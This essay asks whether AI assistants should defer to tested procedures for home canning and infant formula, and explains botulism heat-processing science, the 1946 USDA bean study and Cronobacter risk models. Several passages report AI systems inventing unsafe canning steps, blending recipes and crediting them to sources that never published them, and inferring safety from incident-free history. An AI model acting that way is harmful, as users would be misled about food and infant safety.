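# Should AI assistants defer to validated procedures in high-stakes household tasks?

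## What is a validated procedure, and what does deferring to it mean?

People ask AI assistants for help with household tasks, and for most of these a rough answer does little harm. Agencies, laboratories and manufacturers have tested instructions for a few riskier tasks, such as preserving food in jars, mixing powdered baby formula and working out how much medicine to give at home. A small departure from these instructions can injure or kill someone, with no visible sign that anything went wrong. An assistant asked about such a task can compose its own answer or give the tested instructions.

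Suppose a user without a pressure canner asks an assistant to adapt a grandmother's recipe for canned green beans to an ordinary pot. A pressure canner is a heavy locking pot that holds steam under pressure and so gets hotter than boiling water can. The assistant could easily write fluent instructions, but they would be unsafe if they called for canning plain beans in boiling water. Green beans are a low-acid food (pH above 4.6), so the bacterium that causes botulism can grow in them and make toxin. *Let's Preserve* (2023), from Penn State Extension, an American state university's public advice service, rules out a boiling-water bath for them altogether.

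### The terms

A validated procedure is a set of steps that somebody has shown to be safe, by measurement or trial, within stated conditions. Penn State's procedure for canning plain green beans is an example. The cook leaves an inch of space at the top of each jar, lets steam escape from the pressure canner for 10 minutes, then brings it up to pressure and holds it there for 20 minutes for pint jars or 25 for quarts. On a canner with a dial gauge, the pressure is 11 pounds up to 2,000 feet above sea level and more at higher altitudes. The conditions (jar size, altitude, type of gauge) are as much a part of the procedure as the steps. Penn State Extension's *The Science of Home Food Preservation* (2024) lists what a laboratory measures when it tests a recipe, including acidity, the thickness of the food, the size of the pieces and how well heat penetrates the jar. Because these factors interact,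 changing one can invalidate the result for the whole recipe.

A validating body is the agency, laboratory or manufacturer that tests and publishes a procedure. For American home canning, that mostly means the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the university extension services, though University of Illinois Extension's *Credible Food Preservation Resources* also accepts recipes from some commercial brands.

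A critical limit is a number a procedure must meet to be safe, such as a temperature, time, acidity or maximum dose. The term comes from food manufacturing. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *HACCP* (2023), guidance on controlling hazards in food production, describes critical limits as measurable or observable values that separate acceptable products from unacceptable ones. For a quart of beans, 25 minutes at the right pressure is such a limit. The published test does not cover 20 minutes, although that might turn out to be harmless in many kitchens.

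A permitted change is a variation that the validating body has tested or explicitly allows. For example, a cook may leave the salt out of canned vegetables because it only adds flavour there, according to Penn State Extension's *What Can You Change in a Canning Recipe?* (2025). *Play it Safe! Safe Changes and Substitutions to Tested Canning Recipes* (Blakeslee, Garden-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) allows up to one clove of garlic per jar but forbids thickening with flour. Improvising means giving steps or numbers for a change that nobody has validated, such as three hours of boiling instead of 25 minutes under pressure.

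The same terms apply to the other two tasks. The manufacturer of an infant formula sets the amount of powder for each measure of water. A parent who follows the label's figures for a larger bottle is making a permitted change, and an assistant that suggests extra water to make the formula last longer is improvising. For a children's painkiller, one critical limit is the most a child may take in 24 hours. Some labels allow a parent to go by the child's age when the weight is unknown, which is a permitted change, but cutting up an adult's tablet according to an assistant's arithmetic is not.

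### Why these tasks differ from ordinary cooking

A cook can taste that a stew is too salty, but can't check home-canned food for botulinum toxin that way. *Home-Canned Foods*, from the US public health agency CDC, warns that nobody can see, smell or taste the toxin and that even a small taste of it can be deadly. Infant formula with too much water still looks like milk, and an overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) can damage the liver while the patient feels more or less well.

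The harm is also delayed and rare. *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right* (Weisskirch, 2026) reports that symptoms of botulism typically start 12 to 36 hours after the meal, and that the United States had a median of 19 laboratory-confirmed foodborne cases a year from 2001 to 2017. The low count alone cannot prove that tested methods work, although Weisskirch, a volunteer with the University of California's food preservation programme, takes it as proof. A small hazard and a well-controlled one would both produce few cases, so the argument has to rest on the laboratory measurements.

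Family experience is poor evidence of safety because failures are rare. Weisskirch quotes a common refrain, "My grandmother did it this way for fifty years and nobody died." Suppose that a method leaves toxin in one jar out of 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that a family puts up 100 jars a year for 50 years. The chance that all 5,000 jars are harmless is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%, so most families using this dangerous method would never produce a toxic jar. If the risk were one jar in 1,000, the chance would fall below 1%, so the grandmother's record is good evidence against a large risk but very weak evidence against a small one. The one-in-10,000 risk matters more when an assistant spreads the method, because 10,000 households canning at the same rate would produce about 100 toxic jars a year.

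Penn State Extension's *Update Canning Recipes* (2025) traces many inherited methods to trial and error, in which families repeated whatever seemed to work and wrongly took a sealed jar to mean safe food. An AI assistant can make the same kind of mistake. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that remember earlier conversations, includes a risk type in which the agent infers safety from a history without incidents. In one scenario, a user has left soup on the stove overnight, as the family has done for decades. The scenario illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show how common it is.

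Finally, the damage can be permanent or fatal, so a user may learn from a mistake too late to correct it. Weisskirch notes that antitoxin can halt the paralysis botulism causes but cannot reverse existing paralysis, and that some patients need a ventilator for weeks or months. Seventeen patients, about 5%, died in the period covered by those case counts.

### Forms of deference

An assistant defers when it gives the user the validated procedure, or points to it, instead of composing its own. Deferring can take at least four forms, with very different consequences for the owner of the green beans.

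The bluntest option is to refuse. Refusing keeps a bad recipe out of the answer, but the user still has the beans and the grandmother's instructions, and may follow them anyway. Refusing is also needless here, because the assistant could answer safely.

An assistant can instead name a source, as the CDC does when it tells home canners to use only recipes that follow the USDA's *Complete Guide to Home Canning*, even if a trusted relative offers a different one. Naming a source leaves little room for error, provided the source is current (University of Illinois Extension advises against any canning recipe published before 1994). But the user still has to find the right page and the right row of the table.

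Reproducing the source's steps exactly saves the user that work. The assistant then has to include the conditions attached to every number, so it needs to ask about jar size, altitude and the type of gauge. This user can't follow the exact canning procedure without the equipment, so the assistant should say so and suggest another validated procedure that the user can carry out. Freezing is the obvious choice. Penn State Extension says to boil small pieces for 2 minutes or large ones for 3, cool them quickly, drain them and pack them for the freezer. If the user wants jars on a shelf, K-State Research and Extension allows a boiling-water canner for pickled beans, but the assistant would need a tested pickle recipe and could not just add vinegar to the grandmother's recipe.

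Adapting a procedure within its permitted changes is the most helpful form of deference, and the most demanding. Penn State Extension suggests finding a tested recipe close to the family one and adding the missing ingredients when the food is ready to cook and serve, and Mississippi State University Extension gives similar advice. The user could keep much of the grandmother's dish this way, by putting the garlic in the jar and adding anything starchy in the pan afterwards. Some rules for permitted changes take a little reasoning to apply. For example, Blakeslee and colleagues let a cook combine vegetables if each one has a tested recipe and the jar gets the longest of the processing times.

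Official sources also disagree about which adaptations are safe. Penn State Extension lets cooks vary the amount of dried herbs and spices, while Blakeslee and colleagues forbid any increase in a tested salsa. University of Illinois Extension allows no changes or substitutions, and Utah State University Extension's *Ask an Expert* (2026) leaves no room for creativity in canning. Penn State Extension's own articles differ on salt. Its 2024 article lets cooks alter salt to taste as a general exception, but its 2025 article excludes pickles and sauerkraut because fermented vegetables depend on the correct salt concentration. An assistant using only the 2024 article could tell someone to cut the salt in sauerkraut and believe it was following the rules. Where sources conflict, the cautious course is to follow the stricter one, and not to rely on a general article for a change that a page on the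 specific food does not allow.

### How an assistant produces a recipe or a dose

The language model behind an assistant learns from a very large body of text and writes its answer a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. It may reproduce a well-known passage word for word. More often, it generates details such as the processing time in a recipe or the number of millilitres in a dose from patterns across many documents, rather than from a single source. Many assistants can also search the web and add text from selected pages to the model's input before it writes. Searching reduces reliance on outdated information and gives the user sources to check, but the model still composes the answer, often from several pages at once.

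Either route can mix tested and untested material, because they look alike on the page. In *Adherence of Food Blog Salsa Recipes to Home Canning Guidelines*, Savoie and Perry (2019) checked 56 recipes from 43 blogs and found that only five (9%) contained enough acid for their vegetables. Their benchmark was a tested recipe with 2.33 tablespoons of bottled lemon juice per cup of peppers and onions. Another tested recipe has only 1.9, so the benchmark may have been too strict for a few recipes, but the blogs averaged just 0.94. Recipes that followed more of the official guidance overall had no better acid ratio, and blogs with more followers did no better either. Favouring complete and popular pages would therefore not help a model or search engine avoid recipes with too little acid.

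Levitt, in *Google AI summaries are ruining the livelihoods of recipe writers*, reported that Google's AI Mode, a search feature that answers with composed text, blended elements of similar recipes from several creators into something hardly recognisable. The marketing news site PPC Land described a key lime pie recipe that AI Mode attributed to the blog Inspired Taste, with ingredients and instructions that the bloggers had never published. These complaints come from people whose income depends on visits to their sites, and they give no error rate, but they show that an answer can name a source without reproducing it. A bad pie recipe wastes time and ingredients, but when someone is canning beans, putting a trusted source's name on improvised steps could be worse than naming no source, because it gives the user a reason to stop checking.

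Google later changed AI Mode to link to more recipe sites, but Search Engine Roundtable doubted that this would stop it from blending recipes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personal Intelligence Creates AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026) described the same problem in a feature that tailors answers to a user's history, and suggested that people probably trust such answers more. Extension staff have begun to warn about canning in particular. Christi Evans, a food safety specialist, cautions in Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026) that AI-generated information can look reliable when the recipe is unsafe.

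### How many people ask

In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 25% of US adult citizens had used AI for recipes or cooking advice, 30% for health advice and 34% for step-by-step instructions. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so people also get AI-written answers without going to a chatbot.

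None of these figures is specific to questions about canning, formula or doses. The closest is from Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), which reports that 22% of adults used chatbots for information about treatments. Nearly all respondents who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the answers were right when the hazard is one nobody can see or taste, and the grandmother's clean record is weak evidence for the same reason.

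When should an assistant give the validated procedure for a task of this kind instead of improvising? Green beans are an easy case because the official sources agree about boiling water and the user can safely freeze the beans instead. The answer is less obvious when the sources disagree, when nobody has tested a procedure for the user's situation, or when the user cannot follow the existing one.

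## How is a home canning procedure validated?

The 25-minute processing time for a quart of green beans depends on two measurements that a recipe doesn't contain: how much heat kills the spores of the botulism bacterium, and how quickly that heat reaches the slowest-warming part of the jar. Bacteriologists worked out the first in the 1920s, and USDA researchers measured the second for home canners in the 1940s.

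### Why a sealed jar suits the bacterium

*Clostridium botulinum* lives in soil, and its spores come into the kitchen on vegetables. A spore is a dormant form of the bacterium that can survive hours of boiling. It becomes dangerous in food when it germinates, multiplies and makes toxin, which requires moisture, a mild temperature, low acidity and almost no oxygen. A sealed jar of beans on a pantry shelf provides all of these. Canning drives out the air, and even a short boil kills most of the ordinary microbes that might otherwise have noticeably spoiled the beans. An underheated jar can therefore hold live botulinum spores without any microbes that compete with them.

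Acid takes away one of the conditions. On the pH scale a lower number means more acid, and at 4.6 or below the spores do not germinate, according to FSIS's *Principles of Thermal Processing* (2005), a training text from the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service. Someone canning peaches or pickles can leave botulinum spores alive in the jar without harm. Boiling water only has to deal with yeasts, moulds and the less resistant bacteria. Above 4.6 the heat has to destroy the spores themselves, and in practice that takes a pressure canner. (Potatoes that a cook had canned in boiling water caused an outbreak in Ohio in 2015.)

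The toxin is much easier to destroy than the spores. USDA's *Complete Guide to Home Canning* (2009, revised 2015) advises anyone who may have strayed from the approved methods to boil low-acid and tomato foods for 10 minutes before eating them, plus a minute for each additional 1,000 feet of elevation. This is a last precaution against toxin already in the jar. USDA adds that it is not recommending eating food known to be badly underprocessed.

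### How much heat it takes

At a constant temperature, each extra minute kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving spores. Laboratories measure the rate by heating a known number of spores at several temperatures, for several lengths of time, and counting the survivors. The D-value is the time needed to kill 90% of the spores at a given temperature, a 1-log reduction. In an example from FSIS, 3 minutes at 240 °F (116 °C) reduces 100,000 spores to 10,000, so D at that temperature is 3 minutes. The z-value is the rise in temperature that cuts D to a tenth. For *C. botulinum*, it is about 18 °F (10 °C).

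Commercial canners traditionally aim for a 12-log reduction, which leaves one spore in a trillion alive. FSIS gives the example of a container with a trillion spores and puts the chance of a survivor at one in a billion. These figures are inconsistent, because a 12-log reduction of a trillion spores leaves one survivor on average. A one-in-a-billion chance corresponds to a starting load of 1,000 spores. Both loads are far above what food normally carries (FSIS cites 0.1 to 7 spores per kilogram of meat), so the target leaves a large safety margin.

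*C. botulinum* has a D-value of about 0.21 minutes at 121.1 °C (250 °F), so the 12-log target takes 12 × 0.21, or about 2.5 minutes, at that temperature. For other temperatures, food scientists use the lethal rate:

L = 10^((T − 121.1)/10)

T is the temperature of the food in °C, and L is the number of minutes at 121.1 °C that achieve the same killing as one minute at T. Dividing 2.5 by L gives the number of minutes at T needed to reach the target.

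| Temperature of the food | Where a cook would meet it | L | Time for a 12-log reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 °C (203 °F) | Boiling water at about 5,000 feet | 0.0025 | 17 hours |
| 100 °C (212 °F) | Boiling water at sea level | 0.0078 | 5.4 hours |
| 115.6 °C (240 °F) | Pressure canner | 0.28 | 9 minutes |
| 121.1 °C (250 °F) | Reference temperature for commercial canning | 1 | 2.5 minutes |

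Suppose a family recipe calls for three hours of boiling. At sea level, where water boils at 100 °C, this gives about a 6.7-log reduction in spores, which is enough for most jars because they contain few spores to begin with. In mountains where water boils at 95 °C, the same three hours gives about a 2.1-log reduction. Roughly one spore in 130 survives, which is about 35,000 times as many survivors per jar as at sea level. Both calculations overstate the reduction because they assume that the middle of the jar is at boiling point from the first minute.

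Canners often ask why soup that is already cooked needs a pressure canner. *Home Canning Top 5 Safety Questions*, the Partnership for Food Safety Education's interview with Elizabeth Andress, a food scientist and former director of the National Center for Home Food Preservation, includes this question. By the formula, an hour at a full boil supplies less than half a minute of the 2.5 minutes that the target requires.

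USDA's figure for low-acid food in boiling water is 7 to 11 hours, compared with 5.4 hours in the table. Part of the difference is probably heating time, since the 5.4 hours starts only when the coldest food in the jar has reached 100 °C. The rest is probably safety margin. FSIS notes that processors sometimes use 3 minutes at 250 °F as the minimum, equivalent to 6.4 hours of boiling. The target in the USDA study that produced the green bean times was 5 minutes, equivalent to 10.7 hours. USDA may have arrived at its range some other way, but those two targets plus some heating time come close to it. Either way, the figure shows why people use pressure canners and should not be used as a boiling-water recipe.

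### The study behind the green bean times

By the early 1940s, most American home canning times were commercial times that advisers had lengthened. Toepfer, Reynolds and colleagues (1946) called this method "rather arbitrary" in *Home Canning Processes for Low-Acid Foods*. The commercial times were for tin cans, which factories cool quickly in water, whereas glass jars at home stay hot for a long time. Advisers had also added large safety margins, and the food often came out overcooked. Their USDA team measured what happens in a home canner and based its vegetable times on more than 3,000 jars.

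Researchers first find the cold spot, the place in the jar that heats most slowly. In food that barely moves, such as applesauce, it is at the centre. In thin liquids, which circulate as they warm, it is about a third of the way up from the base. *Retort Processing Guidelines* (2014), from IFTPS, an institute of thermal processing specialists, defines the cold spot in mixed food as the slowest-heating piece in the slowest-heating place. Toepfer and colleagues passed thin temperature sensors, called thermocouples, through the lids and fixed the tips in the slowest-heating region.

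They then canned the food as a household would. They bought vegetables at a local market, used ordinary aluminium canners with a full load of jars, and let steam escape for 10 minutes before closing the vent. Air trapped in a canner makes it run cooler than its gauge indicates. They started timing when the canner reached 240 °F and kept recording until the food had cooled below 190 °F.

One test run isn't enough, because jars vary widely even when the cook does everything the same way. Toepfer and colleagues processed 73 quart jars of pork for 90 minutes each. The total killing effect at the cold spot ranged from the equivalent of 5.9 minutes at 250 °F to 21.6 minutes, with an average of 15.0. A home canner who tested a single jar could have gotten a result at either end of that range.

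To get those totals, the researchers converted each temperature reading into a lethal rate with the formula above, plotted the rates against time and measured the area under the curve. Food scientists call the result F₀, the total killing expressed as minutes at 250 °F. For pint jars of green beans that spent 20 minutes at 240 °F, F₀ averaged 7.1, and about half of that came after the cook turned off the heat. Across all the vegetables, cooling supplied an average of 50% of F₀ in pint jars and 36% in quarts.

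A cook could easily undo the contribution of slow cooling without realising it. Someone in a hurry might run cold water over the canner, and an assistant might suggest it, since cooling seems to do nothing. With beans, that would remove much of the safety margin without changing how the jars look.

The researchers then used the measurements to set a processing time. They plotted F₀ against minutes of processing, fitted a straight line, and drew a second line 2.6 standard errors below it. They read the time off the lower line so that only about one jar in 200 should miss the target. Had they used the first line, which showed when the average jar met the target, about half of all jars would have fallen short. For green beans they set the target at an F₀ of 5.0, nearly twice the 2.78 minutes that earlier laboratory work had given for destroying botulinum spores, so a jar that narrowly missed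 the target would still have had enough heat to prevent botulism. The resulting times were 20 minutes for pints and 25 for quarts.

Finally, the researchers checked the calculation with live spores. They used a relative of the botulism bacterium, known as No. 3679, whose spores are harder to kill and which produces gas as it grows, which makes failed jars easy to spot. They injected 10,000 spores into the centre of each pint of vegetables, or 30,000 into each quart of pork, processed the jars for different lengths of time, and kept them warm for months. Most of the pork jars processed for 60 minutes spoiled, as did some of those processed for 80 minutes, but none processed for 90 or 100 minutes did. FSIS regards agreement between the calculation and this kind of spore test as the strongest assurance available.

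The researchers also used the spore test to correct the calculation. Peas, lima beans and corn still spoiled at F₀ values above 5.0, which temperature readings alone could not have shown. The researchers therefore raised the target for these foods, to 12.8 in the case of corn.

The team also processed 653 jars with no added spores, alongside the injected ones. Only one spoiled, although some had received so little heat that every injected jar in the same batch failed. Like the grandmother's clean record, the low spoilage rate is weak evidence that the processing was adequate, because most of the jars probably held few spores to begin with.

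The heating measurements are stronger evidence than the bacteriology. Toepfer and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had properly measured how *C. botulinum* dies in each vegetable, so they relied on figures from spores in a neutral salt solution. Their graph for green beans also gave a shorter time that would just meet the botulism minimum, but they declined to recommend it because those measurements were missing. The official time therefore includes a safety margin, and a quart of beans might well be safe after 20 minutes. But the margin covers jars that heat slowly and unusually heat-resistant spores, and a cook cannot tell whether a particular jar needs it.

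### Adjusting for altitude

The study gives a temperature, but a canner's gauge shows pressure. The temperature at a given gauge reading depends on altitude, because the gauge measures pressure above that of the surrounding air, which falls with height. At 5,000 feet, a reading of 11 pounds means steam about 3 °C cooler than at sea level. According to the lethality formula, that difference halves the rate at which the heat kills spores.

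The tables correct for altitude by raising the pressure and keeping the time the same. In Penn State Extension's *Let's Preserve Snap Beans*, the dial-gauge pressure rises by a pound for every 2,000 feet above the first 2,000, reaching 14 pounds by 8,000 feet. Weighted gauges can't be adjusted as finely, so their pressure goes from 10 pounds to 15 above 1,000 feet. The same correction applies to acid foods in a pressure canner. In the National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Selecting the Correct Processing Time*, peaches take 10 minutes at any altitude, at 5 pounds up to 1,000 feet and 10 pounds above that.

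### Why a time does not carry over to another recipe

An AI assistant can calculate lethality quickly, but it doesn't have the minute-by-minute temperatures at the cold spot of the user's jar, and nobody can deduce them from a list of ingredients.

Similar vegetables can heat very differently during canning. Spinach and green beans are both green, low-acid vegetables packed in water. In the 1946 tests, pints of beans reached an average F₀ of 7.1 after 20 minutes of processing, while pints of spinach reached only 2.1 after 25 minutes, which is below the minimum for preventing botulism. This is probably because cooked leaves mat together, so water can't circulate between them as it does between pieces of bean.

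Thicker foods also need longer processing. Whole-kernel corn in pints needed 55 minutes, and cream-style corn needed 85. Heat travels through a thin liquid by convection, as warm liquid rises and cooler liquid sinks. Flour, starch or mashing stops this movement, so heat moves inwards more slowly, by conduction.

When food heats by conduction, the heating time rises with the square of the distance the heat has to travel, so a jar 20% wider takes about 44% longer. Large chunks of meat or potato heat slowly for the same reason, even in thin broth. Fat conducts heat poorly and can also shield spores from it. Packing a jar more tightly leaves less liquid to circulate, and filling it with cooler food means it takes longer to reach a temperature that kills spores.

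Calculating how a food heats may not be a reliable substitute for measuring it. *Heat penetration and thermocouple location in home canning* (Etzel, Willmore and Ingham, 2014) compared predicted and measured heating times for three acid foods in pint jars. The heating time was how long the food took to close 90% of the gap between its own temperature and that of the boiling water. For a typical food that heats by conduction, theory predicted 60 to 110 minutes. The measured times were 55 minutes for applesauce, 50 for tomato juice and 27 for cranberries in syrup. The theory was roughly right for the first two but badly off for the cranberries, probably because the syrup was circulating. Tomato juice pours like a liquid, but it heats almost like applesauce because it sets into a weak gel when it stands still.

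Etzel and colleagues placed sensors at eight heights in the jars and ran three trials for each food. The centre heated last but also cooled last, so total killing hardly depended on position. Cooling accounted for 90% of the killing in applesauce and 60% in the other two foods. They concluded that tested recipes for acid foods have a wide safety margin. That seems right for *E. coli*, which dies quickly at these temperatures, but they probably overstated the margin for the heat-resistant spores that can spoil tomato juice, because they combined the spores' D-value with the z-value of *E. coli*.

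Canning laboratories still follow much the same steps as in 1946, with better instruments. Penn State Extension's *Use Validated Recipes to Preserve Foods* describes battery-powered probes that sit inside the jar and send readings to a computer, which calculates the microbial kill for each reading. It also says there is "no easy formula" for processing times.

### Which changes are allowed, and which are not

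A change is safe if it leaves both the acidity and the heating of the jar alone, or alters them in a direction that somebody has tested. That is why a cook can leave the salt out of canned beans but can't thicken them. Tested sources also permit these changes:

- Different acids in canned tomatoes, which are close enough to pH 4.6 to need added acid. North Dakota State University (2026) gives 2 tablespoons of bottled lemon juice per quart, or half a teaspoon of citric acid, or 4 tablespoons of vinegar of 5% acidity. The amounts are not interchangeable: 2 tablespoons of vinegar would be too little.
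- Sugar or salt to mask the sour taste of those tomatoes. Neither affects the acidity, so a cook who dislikes the flavour should add sugar and keep the acid.
- A smaller jar than the recipe lists. Purdue Extension tells canners to give it the time for the next larger size, so it gets more heat than it needs.
- Fruit spread without added sugar, from a recipe designed for it. The National Center for Home Food Preservation points to a peach and pineapple spread in the USDA guide. It takes longer to process than ordinary jam, about as long as a fruit purée.

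The forbidden changes often look just as minor:

- Less sugar in an ordinary jam, or a "jam" made from vegetables or bacon. A high concentration of sugar is what makes jam's short processing time sufficient, as Food Insight's *Preserving Food Safely is More Science Than Art* explains, and a spread that merely looks like jam does not have that protection.
- Extra onions, peppers or meat in an acid recipe. These raise the pH, and Goard and Foote (2015), in *Canning Basics*, have canners treat a mixture of acid and low-acid foods as low-acid.
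- Flour, starch, or extra butter or oil, all of which slow the heating.
- A larger or oddly shaped jar. Purdue Extension limits half-gallon jars to apple and grape juice, and warns that novelty jars may not suit the published times because laboratories tested standard ones.

Whether a change to a canning recipe is safe depends on how it affects acidity and heating. Adding vinegar to a pickle usually makes it safer, but adding more of a vegetable makes it less safe. A smaller jar is fine, but a larger one isn't. An assistant that had learned only that "small changes are usually fine", or that "no change is ever allowed", would get some of these cases wrong. It would do better to work out those effects, then look for a source that has tested the change. That reasoning can be enough to reject a change, but not to set a processing time for a new one.

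### Who does the testing, and what remains untested

In the food industry, a specialist known in regulations as a processing authority sets the time and temperature for each product. FSIS advises manufacturers to consult this specialist before changing a recipe, container or equipment, because even a "seemingly insignificant change" can leave food underprocessed. Home canners have no such specialist to consult, but they can use the USDA guide, the extension services and the National Center for Home Food Preservation at the University of Georgia, which does research and publishes recipes with USDA support.

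The National Center is small for the size of the country it serves. Healthy Canning, a hobbyists' website, reported that in 2016 the Center had one staff member, who also had other university duties. This account is secondhand and a decade old, but it is consistent with Penn State Extension's explanation that approved recipes are scarcer than people would like because testing is slow and expensive.

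Much of the underlying work is also old. *Evolution of USDA Home Canning Recommendations*, a chronology from the National Center for Home Food Preservation, starts with a 1909 bulletin and lists the 1946 study as the beginning of current scientific methods. USDA had advised pressure canning for low-acid vegetables since the early 1920s, but many households kept using boiling water until after the Second World War, according to USDA's *That We May Eat* (1975). The *Complete Guide* replaced four separate bulletins in 1988, and USDA has revised it several times since. The processing times for green beans have not changed since the original tests 80 years ago.

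Differences in equipment are a better reason to be cautious about the 1946 bean times than their age, since heat still moves through a jar of beans as it did then. The 1946 team used household canners that held seven quarts, and a good part of the heat's killing effect on bacteria came while those canners cooled. A small electric pressure cooker heats and cools faster, so the same number of minutes in one could deliver less heat, even if it reached the right temperature. If a user asks an assistant to convert the bean times for such a cooker, the conversion would require a new validation study.

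Some foods have no tested home canning process. Penn State Extension points out that a product sold in supermarkets may have no home equivalent, because manufacturers test their own processes on their own equipment. Most family recipes for soups and sauces have never been tested in a laboratory. Many of them might be safe with enough time under pressure, but nobody has measured how much time they need.

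Toepfer and colleagues published processing times for mashed pumpkin and summer squash in the 1946 bulletin, but the current USDA guide has no entry for either. An assistant that found the bulletin could quote an official USDA processing time for mashed pumpkin, backed by measurements, and still give the user a procedure that USDA no longer offers.

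## How are infant formula instructions validated?

The directions on a tin of powdered infant formula have to control both the concentration of nutrients and salts in the bottle and the number of live bacteria. The manufacturer works out the concentration at the factory, and official sources agree that parents should follow the label exactly. The number of bacteria depends partly on the parent's kitchen, and official bodies have disagreed for two decades about how to control it.

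### Why the amount of water matters

Regulators set the nutrients that formula must supply. The manufacturer then chooses a scoop size and a volume of water so that the mixed feed meets the standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Information for Health Care Professionals on Safe Handling of Infant Formula* says parents should measure the exact amount of water into the bottle before adding the exact amount of powder. Powder takes up room, so if it goes in first and the parent fills the bottle to the line, the feed contains too little water.

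Formula mixed with too little water contains more salt and protein than a baby's kidneys can clear without drawing water from the body, so the baby can become dehydrated. The FDA warns that a baby fed formula with too much water gets too little nutrition and may grow more slowly. If a parent uses three scoops where the label calls for four, every nutrient falls by about a quarter, and the baby would have to drink a third more to make up the difference. A young baby's kidneys also can't remove much extra water, so heavily diluted formula can lower the sodium in the blood enough to cause seizures.

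An assistant that answers from memory could easily give the wrong number of scoops, because scoop sizes differ between brands. The two American formulas in a 2026 laboratory study came with a scoop that holds 8.8 grams, for 2 fluid ounces (59 ml) of water. A typical German label specifies a 4.4-gram scoop. "One scoop for every two ounces" is correct for the American formulas, but with the German scoop it would make formula at about half the American strength. The assistant should ask for the brand, or have the parent read out the label, before it gives a number of scoops.

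### Why the powder is not sterile

Manufacturers make powdered formula either by dissolving all the ingredients in water and spray-drying the mixture, or by spray-drying a base powder and stirring in the heat-sensitive ingredients afterwards, according to *Natural Compounds With Antibacterial Activity Against Cronobacter spp. in Powdered Infant Formula*, a review article. Some combine the two methods. Ingredients added after drying are not heated again, and some bacteria survive spray-drying. Ready-to-feed liquid formula is sterile, but experts at a 2004 meeting of the FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that factories could not make a sterile powder with the technology they had.

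The experts were most concerned about *Salmonella* and *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that microbiologists called *Enterobacter sakazakii* until 2007. *Cronobacter* lives in soil and water and on plants and kitchen surfaces. It can survive in dry powder for up to two years but starts to multiply only when somebody adds water.

Contamination is usually light. WHO's *Safe preparation, storage and handling of powdered infant formula* (2007) cites surveys that found the bacterium in 3 to 14% of samples, at no more than 66 cells per 100 grams. *Recommendations for the hygienic preparation of powdered infant formula* (2022), from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), reports that inspectors in Germany found it in 5.9% of 118 samples in 2006 and in 0.2% of 496 samples in 2010.

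Factory testing cannot rule out *Cronobacter*, because the bacteria sit in clumps. The international standard requires that 30 samples of 10 grams each contain no *Cronobacter*, according to the *Microbiological assessment* (2026) by FSANZ, which sets food standards for Australia and New Zealand. BfR describes a contaminated batch in which the bacterium was found in only 8 of 2,290 samples. Testing only 30 of those samples would have missed it about nine times in ten.

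Infection is very rare. The usual estimate is one case per 100,000 infants a year, but the FAO derived it from only four cases among 402,407 American infants in 2002. *Infant burn injuries related to water heating for powdered infant formula preparation*, a US study, gives two to four reported infections a year from 2015 to 2018 among roughly four million infants, or at most one per million. Infections are likely under-reported everywhere.

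When *Cronobacter* does infect a baby, it can cause meningitis or blood poisoning. Strysko, Cope and colleagues (2020), in *Food Safety and Invasive Cronobacter Infections during Early Infancy, 1961–2018*, give reported death rates as high as 40%. Many survivors have lasting brain damage. About 95% of the patients in published cases were no more than two months old. Doctors consider babies to be at higher risk if they are under about two months old, were born early or underweight, or have weak immunity. But Strysko and colleagues also note infections in healthy full-term babies, and the CDC has described a 14-day-old boy, fed on both breast milk and powdered formula, who needed 21 days of intravenous antibiotics for *Cronobacter* meningitis and recovered.

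Investigators most often trace infections to the powder, but BfR also lists cases traced to water, utensils and breast pumps, and some of the infected babies had never had formula.

### The risk assessment behind the 70 °C rule

WHO's advice to mix the powder with water of at least 70 °C (158 °F) comes from two rounds of modelling. The FAO published the simpler model after the 2004 meeting, as *The development of what-if scenarios using a simple risk assessment model*. It calculates how much the risk changes when one condition in a baseline hospital ward changes. In the baseline, 2.5% of servings contain *Cronobacter* from the powder and a further 0.6% pick it up during preparation. Each feed stands at 25 °C, and the baby finishes it four hours after mixing. The bacteria take about two hours to adjust before multiplying.

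| Change from the baseline | Modelled risk |
|---|---|
| No *Cronobacter* in the powder | 5 times lower |
| No contamination during preparation | 1.24 times lower |
| Baby finishes each feed within 2 hours | 30 times lower |
| Baby finishes each feed after 8 hours | 1,000 times higher |
| 1% of feeds last 10 hours, the rest 4 | 300 times higher |
| Every feed gets a treatment that kills 99.99% of the bacteria | 10,000 times lower |
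| Four feeds in five get that treatment | 5 times lower |

Killing the bacteria in the bottle reduces risk far more than keeping the factory or ward perfectly clean, but only if it happens at every feed. If one feed in five goes untreated, at least a fifth of the original risk remains, however carefully the other four are prepared.

The 99.99% kill, a 4-log reduction, was an assumption in this model. Its developers asked what would follow if a treatment were that effective, and gave hot water as an example. According to BfR, the more detailed model of 2006 predicted a 4-log reduction from water at 70 °C.

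The 2006 modellers compared many ways of handling a feed, varying the water and room temperatures, the container size, the time before feeding, the length of the feed, and whether the formula was refrigerated or re-warmed. WHO reports that water at 70 °C or above cut the risk dramatically, even when the feed lasted two hours in a room at 35 °C. Proper refrigeration of a prepared feed raised the risk by less than 1.3 times.

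Water at around 50 °C generally increased risk the most, unless the baby drank the feed at once. The bacteria survive at that temperature, and the feed then cools through the range in which they multiply fastest. WHO noted that many manufacturers' directions at the time resulted in the use of water at about 50 °C.

With water at 60 °C, the reduction in risk depends heavily on how long the feed stays hot. An official correction to FAO/WHO's *Enterobacter sakazakii and Salmonella in powdered infant formula* gives revised figures after a calculation error was discovered. In a cool room, mixing the feed in a bottle and cooling it to 37 °C within five minutes made the risk 14 times lower. In a 25-litre container that stood for an hour, the risk was more than 100,000 times lower, because that volume cools very slowly. As with canning, the critical limit is a temperature held for a certain time,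 although the advice to parents gives only the temperature.

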